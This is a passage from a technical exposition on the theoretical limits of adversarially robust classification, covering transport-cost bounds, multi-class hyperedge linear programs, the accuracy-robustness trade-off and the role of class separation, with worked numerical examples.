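The other half is that some classifier reaches this limit, or comes as close to it as we like. The proof uses Kantorovich duality, which gives a second way to calculate the transport cost. Suppose that instead of moving the earth yourself, you sell it to a contractor at its original location x for a price f(x) and buy it back at the hole y for a price g(y). You agree only if g(y) − f(x) is never more than the cost of moving the earth from x to y. By duality, the contractor's highest possible profit equals your lowest possible cost of moving the earth.

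Any classifier gives such a set of prices. Let f be 0 at the class-0 examples on which the classifier is robustly correct and 1 at the others. Let g be 1 at the class-1 examples on which it is robustly correct and 0 at the others. The price rises by 1 only between two examples on which the classifier is robustly correct. Two such examples can't conflict, so the trip between them costs 1. The profit is a + b − 1, which equals one minus twice the robust error, so the most profitable prices of this form come from the classifier with the lowest robust error.

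Pydi and Jog's proof shows how to build one. They start from Strassen's theorem, which says that C is the largest possible value of

P₁(S) − P₀(S expanded by 2ε)

over closed sets S, where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the two classes. The part of class 1 inside S can be paired for free only with the part of class 0 within 2ε of S. If there isn't enough of class 0 there, the shortfall has to pay.

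Let a classifier output 1 at every point within ε of S and 0 elsewhere. It is robustly correct on all class-1 examples in S, and it fails on class-0 examples only if they lie within 2ε of S. Its robust error is therefore at most [1 − P₁(S) + P₀(S expanded by 2ε)]/2. With the best S, this bound equals (1 − C)/2.

An average distance is sometimes easier to calculate than C. If a plan moves probability an average distance of W, at most W/(2ε) of it can move further than 2ε, so the lowest robust error is at least (1 − W/(2ε))/2. Pydi and Jog warn that bounds of this kind are often too loose to use. In the six-point example, the smallest average distance is about 2.17, and the bound is slightly below zero because the long move from 10 to 14 dominates the average.

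### Classes of unequal size

If one class is rarer than the other, a plan has to pair up all of the rare class but only part of the common one. Let π be the probability of the rare class, and let C′ be the smallest share of it that a plan must leave without a conflicting partner. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that

lowest robust error = π(1 − C′)

In the first four-point example, the only input with label 0 has probability 1/4, and all of that probability can be paired with the input 2. The formula gives 1/4, which is the robust error of the rule "always label 1".

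The same paper describes a game between a classifier and an attacker. In ordinary space, a best classifier and a worst-case attack both exist, and neither side could gain by learning the other's choice in advance. The worst-case attack moves each example by at most ε to make the two classes' distributions as hard to tell apart as possible. The lowest robust error is the ordinary Bayes error on the resulting distributions.

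### Two bell curves in many dimensions

Bhagoji and colleagues worked out this attack for Gaussian classes. Suppose that the classes are equally common and have means +μ and −μ, and that each of the d features has variance 1 and is independent of the others. The worst attack shifts every example in one class by the same vector z and every example in the other by −z, so the means become ±(μ − z). The adversary picks z from the ε-ball to bring the means as close together as possible. If α is the length of μ − z after the best choice of z,

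lowest robust error = Q(α)

where Q(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can shrink the mean of every feature by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than that:

α² = the sum over all features of max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)²

Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. A classifier that uses the sign of a single feature has an error of 38%. The sum of all 100 features has mean ±30 and standard deviation 10, so a classifier that uses its sign errs only when chance moves the sum more than three standard deviations toward the other class. The adversary can move the sum by 100ε, which leaves its mean α = 10(0.3 − ε) standard deviations from zero.

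| ℓ∞ radius ε | α | Transport cost C | Lowest robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.954 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.683 | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A radius of 0.1 is only a tenth of a standard deviation in each feature, but it multiplies the lowest possible error by about 17 because the adversary can shift every feature by that much at once. If the adversary's total ℓ2 shift is limited to 0.1 instead, α falls only to 2.9 and the lowest robust error is 0.19%.

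The classifier that uses the sign of the sum is optimal at every radius below 0.3, and its standard error is 0.13%. When the features differ in strength, the optimal classifier can depend on the radius. If we add one more feature with mean ±2 and set ε = 0.3, an adversary can completely erase the 100 weak features, so the robust Bayes classifier uses only the strong one. It has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 4.5%. The Bayes classifier uses all the features and has a standard error of 0.016% and a robust error of 17%.

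### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, knowing which pairs conflict is not enough. Suppose three equally likely examples, each with its own label, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and ε = 1 in Euclidean distance. With sides of length 1.9, each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, whereas with sides of length 1.7, the centre of the triangle lies in all three. In both cases the conflict graph is the same, with an edge between every two examples.

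The lowest robust error can be lower if the classifier may be "soft", meaning that it outputs a probability for each label. A soft classifier is equivalent to a randomized one that picks its label with these probabilities. In the larger triangle, a soft classifier can split its probability equally between the two possible labels in each overlap. It is then right half the time on every example, and Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) show in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* that no classifier does better. In the smaller triangle, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre, where the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, so no classifier is right more than a third of the time on average.

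A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one of the three examples in either triangle, so its robust error is at least 2/3. Randomizing therefore lowers this error in the larger triangle but not in the smaller one.

Dai and colleagues record the difference with hyperedges. A hyperedge is a set of examples, all from different classes, whose balls share at least one point. Let p_v be the probability of example v, and q_v the probability that the classifier gives to its true label at the worst point of its ball. The best robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

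maximise the sum of p_v q_v over all examples, with every q_v ≥ 0 and the q_v in each hyperedge adding up to at most 1

Every classifier satisfies these limits, because the label probabilities at a shared point add up to 1. Conversely, for any values of q_v that satisfy the limits, some classifier achieves them. At each point z, it gives each label the largest q_v among the examples with that label whose balls contain z. The examples with these largest values come from different classes and their balls share z, so they form a hyperedge, and the limits ensure that their probabilities add up to at most 1. The classifier can give any remainder to any label.

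The dual of this linear program describes the adversary's strategy. The adversary gives each hyperedge a weight and makes the total weight as small as possible, while ensuring that the weights of the hyperedges containing each example add up to at least that example's probability. The smallest total equals the best robust accuracy. In the larger triangle, each of the three edges gets weight 1/6, for a total of 1/2. The adversary moves each example into one of its two overlaps with equal probability, so the classifier has to choose between two equally likely labels.

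For two classes, the linear program always has a solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1, so randomizing does not help. For more classes, it may have only fractional solutions, as in the larger triangle. Finding the best deterministic classifier then means finding the most probable edge-free set in a general graph. This problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

The linear program can also become too large to solve. With ten classes of 5,000 examples each, about 10³⁷ sets might be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore keep only the small hyperedges, such as those with at most three examples. Leaving out the larger ones removes some limits on the classifier, so the result may overstate robust accuracy, but it is still a valid lower bound on robust error. With a cutoff of three examples, the result is the exact answer to an easier problem in which the adversary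 must give the classifier a list of three labels that includes the right one.

The upper bound comes from an adapted version of the Caro–Wei theorem, which uses the number of edges at each example to guarantee a minimum size for the largest set of examples with no edges between them. The true minimum lies between the two bounds, which are nearly equal on image data at small radii.

### Sudden jumps in the minimum

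A tiny difference in distance can determine whether two balls overlap. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely points from different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary may move each point a distance of up to 1, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes. All three can reach the origin, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If the third point starts any further left, it no longer conflicts with the other two, and the lowest robust error drops to 1/3.

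Small measurement errors can therefore change the result a lot if many pairs lie almost exactly 2ε apart. It is safer to calculate the minimum over a range of radii than at just one.

Kim and Kwon avoid the jump by replacing the adversary's fixed limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)² for each example moved. For two classes, this becomes a partial transport problem, in which some probability may stay unpaired. Under conditions on the distribution, they prove that the lowest risk calculated from n random examples varies around its own average by an amount of order 1/√n, following a bell curve. That average may differ from the true minimum, so this result alone does not give a confidence interval for that minimum. They obtain a version centred on the true value only after adding random noise to the inputs, and that version applies to the noisy distribution.

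### Losses other than counting errors

We usually train neural networks to minimise a loss such as cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network gives to the true label, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. The lowest robust error does not determine how low this loss can go.

For two classes, the 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues keeps the conflict graph's constraints and changes only the loss. The lowest robust cross-entropy is the minimum of the sum of −p_v log q_v over the vertices v, where the two values of q_v on each edge still add up to at most 1. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this to any number of classes and a wide range of convex losses. For cross-entropy with a fixed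 perturbation radius, the constraints again come from the hyperedges.

Replacing robust error with cross-entropy can change which classifier is best. For the two conflicting examples with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the classifier with the lowest robust error gives the common label a probability of 1 throughout the overlap. Its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives the rare example's true label a probability of 0. Cross-entropy is lowest, at about 0.33 with natural logarithms, when the classifier gives the two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the overlap. The robust error of this classifier is 0.18 if it picks its label at random with those probabilities, and 0.1, the lowest possible, if it always outputs the more likely label there.

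The lowest robust cross-entropy on the three examples is log 2 (0.69) in the triangle where only pairs of balls overlap, and log 3 (1.10) in the triangle where all three share a point. No network can go below these values, whatever its size or design.

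## The trade-off when classes touch or overlap

If no gap separates the classes, conflicting pairs exist at every ε above zero. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with label 0 below zero and label 1 above it. A classifier that cuts at 0 has zero standard error, but an adversary can push any input within ε of the cut across it, so the robust error is ε. No other classifier has a lower robust error. In this example, the conflict lowers only robust accuracy. For other distributions, a classifier has to give up standard accuracy to become robust. The best-known example comes from a 2018 paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues.

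### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the label is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label. (Here η is a small fixed number, unrelated to the function η(x).)

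With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

If an ℓ∞ adversary can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, it can shift the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the average's sign then falls to 0.13%. The first feature is ±1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has standard and robust accuracy of 95% each.

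Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier gets the best of both. If ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ:

| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The theorem covers every function of the input, including the Bayes classifier, which combines all the features. With the numbers above, the Bayes classifier has 99.95% standard accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy.

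### Why accuracy and robustness conflict in this example

The proof uses one attack, which doesn't depend on the classifier. The adversary subtracts 2η times the label from every weak feature, which gives these features exactly the distribution they have in the other class.

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy mislabels 1% of unmodified examples. In 5% of these examples, the first feature has the wrong sign while the weak features come from the right class. The classifier can mislabel at most a fifth of that 5%, so it must follow the weak features in at least 80% of these disagreements. After the attack, the weak features always come from the wrong class. The 95% of examples with a correct first feature then look exactly like the disagreements in the unmodified data, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. It therefore labels at most 20% of that 95%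 correctly, or 19% of all examples.

This leaves out classifiers that sometimes go against both kinds of feature. To include them, let a be the probability that the classifier goes against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and b the probability that it does so when the first feature disagrees. Then

standard error = pa + (1 − p)b

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − p)a + pb

Since p is at least 1/2, the second line is never more than p/(1 − p) times the first.

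Classifiers can almost reach the limit here. A classifier that uses the first feature with probability 0.2 and the average of the weak features with probability 0.8 has about 99% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy. Other probabilities give the other points on the line between the two rules.

Ordinary training does not find the robust rule even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a straight boundary, when η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss removes all weight from the weak features and gives accuracy p on both measures. They similarly found that adding weakly predictive pixels to linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

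### How much the example proves

Yang and colleagues make two objections. First, the distribution is not r-separated for any r above zero. The first feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves, which extend without limit, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. By contrast, if a distribution is r-separated with r at least ε, some classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. Second, the bound requires ε to be at least 2η, the full distance between the class means in each weak feature.

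The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose d is still 10,000, but η = 0.12 and ε = 0.18 (1.5η). A classifier can then follow the average of the weak features when it is above 0.09 or below −0.09, and the first feature otherwise. On unmodified data the average is close to 0.12 or −0.12, and the standard accuracy is 99.99%. An adversary can push the average from 0.12 to about −0.06, but this only makes the classifier use the first feature. Its robust accuracy is 94.9%, and no classifier can exceed 95% at this radius. As with two conflicting points, a large loss of standard accuracy may be necessary only when ε reaches the full distance between the means.

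Whether 2η is a large perturbation depends on what it is compared with. Tsipras and colleagues compare it with the first feature, which is ±1, and call it very small. Yang and colleagues compare it with the gap between the means, which it spans entirely. Both comparisons are correct. When thousands of features each carry a little information about the label, an adversary can reverse their combined effect by moving each one only slightly.

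Yang and colleagues also measured the distances between images with different labels in standard datasets. The distances were larger than 2ε, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, so they concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. But distances in a sample cannot rule out a distribution like this one. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, as before, even the closest of a billion pairs with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far above 2ε = 0.12. The sample would look widely separated, although no classifier with 99% standard accuracy on the distribution has robust accuracy above 19%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that a conclusion about the whole distribution also requires assuming that the samples represent it.

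The theorem proves that such distributions exist and that more data or a richer model would not help on them, but it does not prove that photographs are like this. Tsipras and colleagues write that the simplicity of their example "suggests that it is quite prevalent", but this is a conjecture. Yang and colleagues show that separation would remove the conflict, but leave open whether photographs in general are separated. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees with them on the cause of the loss seen in practice, which it attributes to learning algorithms that search only among continuous functions.

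Tsipras and colleagues argue that the trade-off is compatible with human vision, which appears both accurate and robust. They note that people make many mistakes on vision benchmarks and that models already outperform them on some. Models may do so by using fragile features that people ignore, in which case making them robust would be expected to reduce their accuracy somewhat.

### Standard error plus boundary error

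Robust error is the sum of standard error and the boundary error defined earlier. A classifier can often reduce its boundary error by having fewer boundaries, even if this increases its standard error.

In an example from their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its standard error is 0. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always outputs 1 has standard error 1/2 and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 1/2.

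The conflict is extreme here because the stripes are as narrow as the perturbation radius. If the stripes instead have a fixed width w, an adversary can change the Bayes classifier's label only for inputs within ε of a border, which make up about 2ε/w of the total when there are many stripes. This fraction is below the constant classifier's error of 1/2 when ε is less than w/4, so the Bayes classifier is more robust up to that radius and the constant classifier is better beyond it.

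Zhang and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on this sum. It adds a loss for mislabelled examples to a penalty for changes in the network's output within the ε-ball. A weight sets the balance between them, which lets a developer choose a compromise but cannot remove the conflict. In the striped example, the method approaches the Bayes classifier when almost all the weight is on accuracy, and the constant classifier when almost all of it is on stability.

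The method also minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors, and this substitution can itself affect the result. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reviews proofs that no convex loss guarantees the lowest robust error on every distribution. If the data have a density, minimising the common convex losses gives the lowest robust error exactly when the robust Bayes classifier is unique, apart from changes that don't affect robust error.

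A related limit applies to predictors that output numbers or probabilities. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) measures how far an adversary can change the output on each example, then averages the square of this change over the data. For regression with squared error and classification with cross-entropy loss, the standard and adversarial losses add up to at least one sixth of this average. So if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply around typical inputs, making a predictor robust must make it less accurate.

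### Erasing a region or retaining it

Sometimes the most robust classifier never predicts one of the classes. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) consider three classes of points on a line, where each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The middle class makes up 30% of the data and the two outer classes 35% each.

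Suppose the centres are at −2, 0 and 2. The Bayes classifier gives the middle label to inputs between −0.92 and 0.92. Its standard error is 20.5%, and its robust error at ε = 0.5 is 39.9%. A classifier that cuts at 0 and never outputs the middle label gets all of the middle class wrong. Its standard error is 31.6%, but its robust error is only 34.7% because it has one boundary instead of two.

For small ε, the most robust way to divide the line still has a middle region, but once ε passes about 0.35, removing that region is more robust. A stretch of the line about 1.8 wide then changes label at once, and the standard error jumps from about 21% to 32%. Dobriban and colleagues show that such jumps can happen with three classes but not with two.

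With two bell curves, the Bayes and robust Bayes classifiers can still differ, as in the earlier examples with unequal class frequencies and with features of different strength. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the robust classifier has strictly lower standard accuracy, even with unlimited data, when its boundary has a different direction from the Bayes boundary.

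The same choice arises within a single class. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Label 0 has probability 1/2 + h on an "island" of width h, and label 1 has that probability everywhere else. A classifier can either output 1 everywhere or output 0 on the island and 1 elsewhere.

Erasing gives the less likely label to a fraction h of the inputs, and each of these adds 2h to the error, for a total of 2h². Retaining the island adds no standard error, but an adversary can change the label of any input within ε of its two borders. Such inputs make up 4ε of the total. Each is now a certain failure instead of one with probability 1/2 − h, so the total cost is 4ε(1/2 + h). For ε = 0.01, the increases in robust error above the Bayes error are:

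| Width of the island | Erase | Retain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.028 |

It is better to erase the narrow island and keep the wide one. The two losses are about equal when h² = ε, so the break-even width is roughly √ε, or 0.1 here, which is much wider than the perturbation.

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves a general version of this. They consider any number of separate intervals, each at least ε long. The k-th interval contains two stretches of width about h_k, one where label 1 is more likely and one where label 0 is. In both, the more likely label leads by at least about h_k^β, where β describes how smoothly η(x) varies. At β = 1, for instance, its slope is bounded. Then every classifier satisfies

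excess standard error + Pr[ f changes label within the ball ] ≥ c × the sum of min(h_k^(β+1), ε)

for some constant c. A classifier with a single label on an interval is wrong about a stretch of width h_k, where each point costs about h_k^β. This produces the first quantity in the minimum. If it uses both labels, the label changes somewhere in the interval, and the inputs within ε of that change have a total length of order ε.

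Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra robust error, R_ε(f) − R(f*), where f* is the Bayes classifier, is between half of the left side and the whole of it. If f changes label within the ball around an input, one of the two labels is wrong, so a robust failure is certain. The Bayes error at that input is between 0 and 1/2, so the extra error there is between 1/2 and 1.

### How fast the cost falls

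The total cost depends on how many islands a distribution can have. Zhang and colleagues limit this with a number α. They assume that the probability of η(X) lying within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α, so a small α allows many inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely. They also assume that the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube without very dense or empty areas. On the worst distribution of this kind, the lowest possible robust error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount of order

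- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ is below 1
- ε if αβ is above 1

At αβ = 1, the order is ε, with an extra logarithmic factor when β > 1. If the smoothness differs between directions, β is the smoothness in the roughest direction.

When β = 1 and α = 1/2, the trade-off is of order ε^(3/4), so dividing the radius by 100 divides the trade-off by about 32. In the worst case, there are about ε^(−1/4) islands of the break-even width √ε, and each contributes about ε.

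Having only n examples, rather than the full distribution, adds a second error. In one dimension, with the same α and β, this error is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.001 for a million examples, which equals the error the attack adds at ε = 0.0001. At much larger radii, more data makes little difference. Extra dimensions slow learning but do not change the order of the error from the attack.

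Zhang and colleagues also calculate how the attack's cost changes if a learner may give up only a limited amount of standard accuracy. Call this limit b. For β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the orders of magnitude are:

| Allowed excess standard error b | Attack's cost in robust error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Between the two ends, the added robust error is ε/b^(1/3). When b is small, the classifier has to keep islands that are only about as wide as ε, and every border adds robust error. A larger b lets it erase wider islands. Beyond b = 0.032, it has already erased every island up to the break-even width, so giving up more accuracy doesn't help. The theorem covers β up to 1 with αβ below 1, and b cannot be smaller than the error due to limited data.

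Requiring the best rate for standard error can therefore slow the improvement in robust error. In the one-dimensional case with ε = 1/√n, the best possible excess robust error is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner that also has the best standard rate can reach only n^(−1/3). The ratio of the second rate to the first grows without limit, but very slowly, and is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

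Their own learning method removes islands by smoothing its estimate of η(x), and it chooses the amount of smoothing by measuring robust error on held-out examples. On a small dataset of 569 breast tumour records with three features each, the method's test error averaged 6.4% over a range of radii, slightly below the 6.8% for a neural network trained on adversarial examples and the 7.0% for TRADES.

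### How far the boundary moves

Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let ε shrink, instead of looking for the worst distribution at each radius. They show that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two optimal boundaries is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and √ε if it has corners.

Two rough calculations explain these rates. Suppose the Bayes classifier gives label 1 inside a disc of radius 1, and the density difference at distance t from the edge is about t. Shrinking the disc by a small amount s mislabels a thin ring, which adds about πs² to the error. It also shortens the boundary by 2πs, which reduces robust error by about 2πsε. The total is lowest at s = ε.

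If the region has a sharp corner, the classifier can round it off to a depth r. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the error from points near the boundary by about εr. The mislabelled area is proportional to r² and the density difference there to r, so rounding also adds error of order r³. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε. At ε = 0.01, the robust boundary moves by about 0.01 along a smooth edge and 0.1 at a corner, up to constants. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) describes how the boundary moves as ε grows and finds that the movement depends on the boundary's curvature and the density of the data near it.

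The earlier paper *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) proved a much weaker rate, ε^(1/(d+2)), and gave ε as the expected true rate. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the old expression is about 0.999, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The exponents in the new rates don't depend on the dimension d, but the constants still grow with it.

These results are compatible with the rates for the worst distribution. If a fixed distribution meets Morris and colleagues' assumptions, its islands don't shrink as ε does. Once the break-even width falls below the size of the smallest island in a bounded region, the robust Bayes classifier keeps all the islands there and only adjusts their edges. In the example with three bell curves, the middle region survives at every ε below about 0.35, and its edges move only slightly over that range. Zhang and colleagues,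 by contrast, choose a new distribution for each ε, with islands of exactly the most damaging size.

A small shift in the boundary lowers standard accuracy very little. If a smooth boundary moves by about ε, the inputs that change label lie in a strip of width ε, where the two classes are almost equally likely. The loss of standard accuracy is therefore of order ε², while the unavoidable robust error is of order ε. In the earlier example with two bell curves of unequal frequency, at ε = 0.5 the robust Bayes classifier loses 2.5 percentage points of standard accuracy, and the adversary adds 7.4 points to the lowest possible error. At ε = 0.05, these figures fall to about 0.01 and 0.8 points.

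The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the example as a limit on linear classifiers when they contrast it with their own result. A more flexible model would therefore not escape the conflict, which disappears when ε becomes small compared with η. With η = 0.03, the sign of the average has a robust accuracy of only 0.13% at ε = 0.06, but 99.65% at ε = 0.003. Flexibility still matters in general, because a model that cannot form the right boundary may lose accuracy that a smaller ε does not restore.

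A nearby robust boundary may also be very hard to find from data. Morris and colleagues prove a version of their result for a classifier that minimises robust error on a sample, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension d. The number is roughly ε^(−1.5d) for boundaries with corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for smooth ones. With only ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples, respectively.

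## Separation between classes and weaker assumptions

A gap between the classes removes the conflict. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two possible examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, so 0.1-separated classes are at least 0.2 apart. Half the gap, r, is the useful quantity because an adversary can push examples from both classes towards the middle. Other papers use different conventions. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026), for example, uses "margin γ" for the whole gap, so its γ equals 2r.

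An input is "possible" for a class if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains examples of that class with positive probability.

### Why a gap is enough

Suppose we know all the possible inputs of each class and give every point the label of the nearest class. Let x be a possible input in class A, and let x′ be a point at most ε from x. For any possible input b in another class, the triangle inequality gives

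‖x − b‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − b‖

The left side is at least 2r and the first term on the right is at most ε, so x′ is at least 2r − ε from b. The distance from x′ to x is at most ε. If ε < r, then ε < 2r − ε, so x′ is closer to class A than to any other class and gets the label A. The classifier therefore has zero robust error, and the distribution is robustly realizable if we allow every function as a classifier. The proof works for any number of classes and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

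For example, let class 0 occupy the interval from 0 to 1 and class 1 the interval from 1.5 to 2. The gap is 0.5, so r = 0.25, and the nearest-class rule puts its boundary at 1.25. An adversary with ε = 0.2 can move the input 1 as far as 1.2, which is 0.2 from class 0 and 0.3 from class 1.

At ε = r, a perturbed example can be equally close to two classes. If two equally likely examples from different classes are exactly 2r apart, their midpoint is within r of both, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2 on them. Yang and colleagues include this case in their theorem, but the last step of their proof shows only that the true class is at least as close as the others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) rule out such ties in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* by requiring the distance between classes to be greater than 2r.

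Separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but many accurate classifiers on the same data are not robust. In the example, a cut at 1.01 also has zero standard error, but an adversary can cross it by moving an input at 1 by 0.01. The nearest-class rule requires knowledge of every possible input. A nearest-neighbour learner, which copies the label of the closest training example, only approximates this rule.

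### Local Lipschitzness

A neural network usually computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the best score. Yang and colleagues show that slowly changing scores are enough for separated data. They call a function f, with one score fᵢ per class, L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every class i and every x′ within r of x. The constant L limits how much a score can change per unit of distance from x. The condition applies only near the data, so the scores may change abruptly elsewhere.

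Their construction sets fᵢ(x) to the distance from x to class i, divided by r, and outputs the class with the lowest score. Moving a point by some distance changes its distance to any set by at most that much, so each fᵢ has Lipschitz constant L = 1/r. At a possible example, the true class has score 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. A move of length ε changes each score by at most ε/r, so the true class keeps the lowest score as long as ε is less than r.

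The same reasoning applies to any scores. If the true class's score at x exceeds the next highest by m, no move shorter than m/(2L) can change the label, provided that the Lipschitz condition holds over that distance. In the example with two intervals, m is 2 at the input 1 and L is 4, so the bound is again 0.25.

The safe radius depends on how large the lead m is relative to L, which limits how fast the scores can change, so a small L is not enough by itself. If every class has the same constant score, L = 0 but no class leads. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so the safe radius doesn't change.

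### Why a gap is nearly necessary

Conversely, zero robust error requires deterministic labels and classes at least 2ε apart, as Chowdhury and Urner conclude. This follows from the earlier argument about overlapping balls.

Zero robust error is possible if the gap between the classes is above 2ε and impossible if it is below 2ε. At exactly 2ε, it depends on how much probability lies at the edges of the gap.

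This direction needs more than the triangle inequality, because it assumes that the adversary can reach the midpoint between two examples, as it can in ordinary space. If the adversary can submit only certain inputs, the midpoint may not be one of them, and a smaller gap between the classes may be enough.

### What separation does not require

Separated classes need not be linearly separable. Yang and colleagues illustrate their construction with two interleaved spirals, which have a gap between them everywhere although no straight line divides them. Classes can also be linearly separable without a gap, as in the earlier example, where the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the label changes at 0.

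Even when a straight boundary divides separated classes, it may be far less robust than a curved one. If class A has two examples, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and class B has one, at (0, 0.1), the classes are about 1.005 apart, so the nearest-class rule is robust at any radius up to 0.5. Every straight line that separates the classes passes between the class-B example and the segment joining the other two, so it comes within 0.05 of at least one example.

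Separation also does not require each class to form a tight cluster. If one class fills the interval from 0 to 100 and the other the interval from 101 to 200, they are 0.5-separated, although most pairs of points within a class are much further apart than the gap between the classes. Tight clusters can also be very close together, since two clusters 0.01 wide could lie 0.001 apart.

The distance between class means is also a poor guide to separation. Two classes on circles of radius 1 and 3 around the same centre have identical means, yet they are 1-separated. Two equally common, normally distributed classes with standard deviation 1 and means 20 apart are not r-separated for any r above zero, because both distributions extend without limit. But the lowest robust error a classifier can achieve on them at ε = 1 is about 10⁻¹⁹. A useful assumption should allow for classes like these, which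 are separated for practical purposes.

### Allowing exceptions

One weaker assumption is that the classes are more than 2ε apart after some examples are removed. The lowest robust error is then at most the total probability of the removed examples, as with the conflict graph.

This bounds the robust error of the best robust classifier, but not that of the Bayes classifier, which may have boundaries in bad places. Chowdhury and Urner's margin rate measures the Bayes classifier directly. Because Bayes classifiers can differ at inputs that never occur, they pick one by giving each such input the label of the nearest region of possible inputs. Write f* for this classifier. The margin rate at radius r is

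Φ(r) = Pr[ f*(z) ≠ f*(X) for some z within r of X ]

A distribution is strongly separable if Φ(r) = 0 for some r > 0. Unlike r-separation, this allows random labels. Suppose the inputs form two distant groups, and the label is 1 with probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Examples with different labels can then be arbitrarily close together, but no example is near the Bayes boundary.

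Now let g* be a robust Bayes classifier at radius ε. All four of the relevant errors lie within Φ(ε) of each other:

R(f*) ≤ R(g*) ≤ R_ε(g*) ≤ R_ε(f*) ≤ R(f*) + Φ(ε)

The first inequality holds because f* has the lowest standard error, the second because robust error is never below standard error, and the third because g* has the lowest robust error. The last inequality holds because f* makes a robust error on an example only if it mislabels the example or gives a different label to some point within ε of it.

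Chowdhury and Urner's theorem, whose bounds appeared earlier, follows. If Φ(ε) is at most e, the Bayes classifier's robust error is within e of the lowest possible robust error, and the optimal robust classifier's ordinary error is within e of the lowest possible ordinary error. If labels are deterministic, the Bayes classifier is always right, so the robust classifier is wrong wherever the two disagree, and they disagree on at most a fraction e of the inputs.

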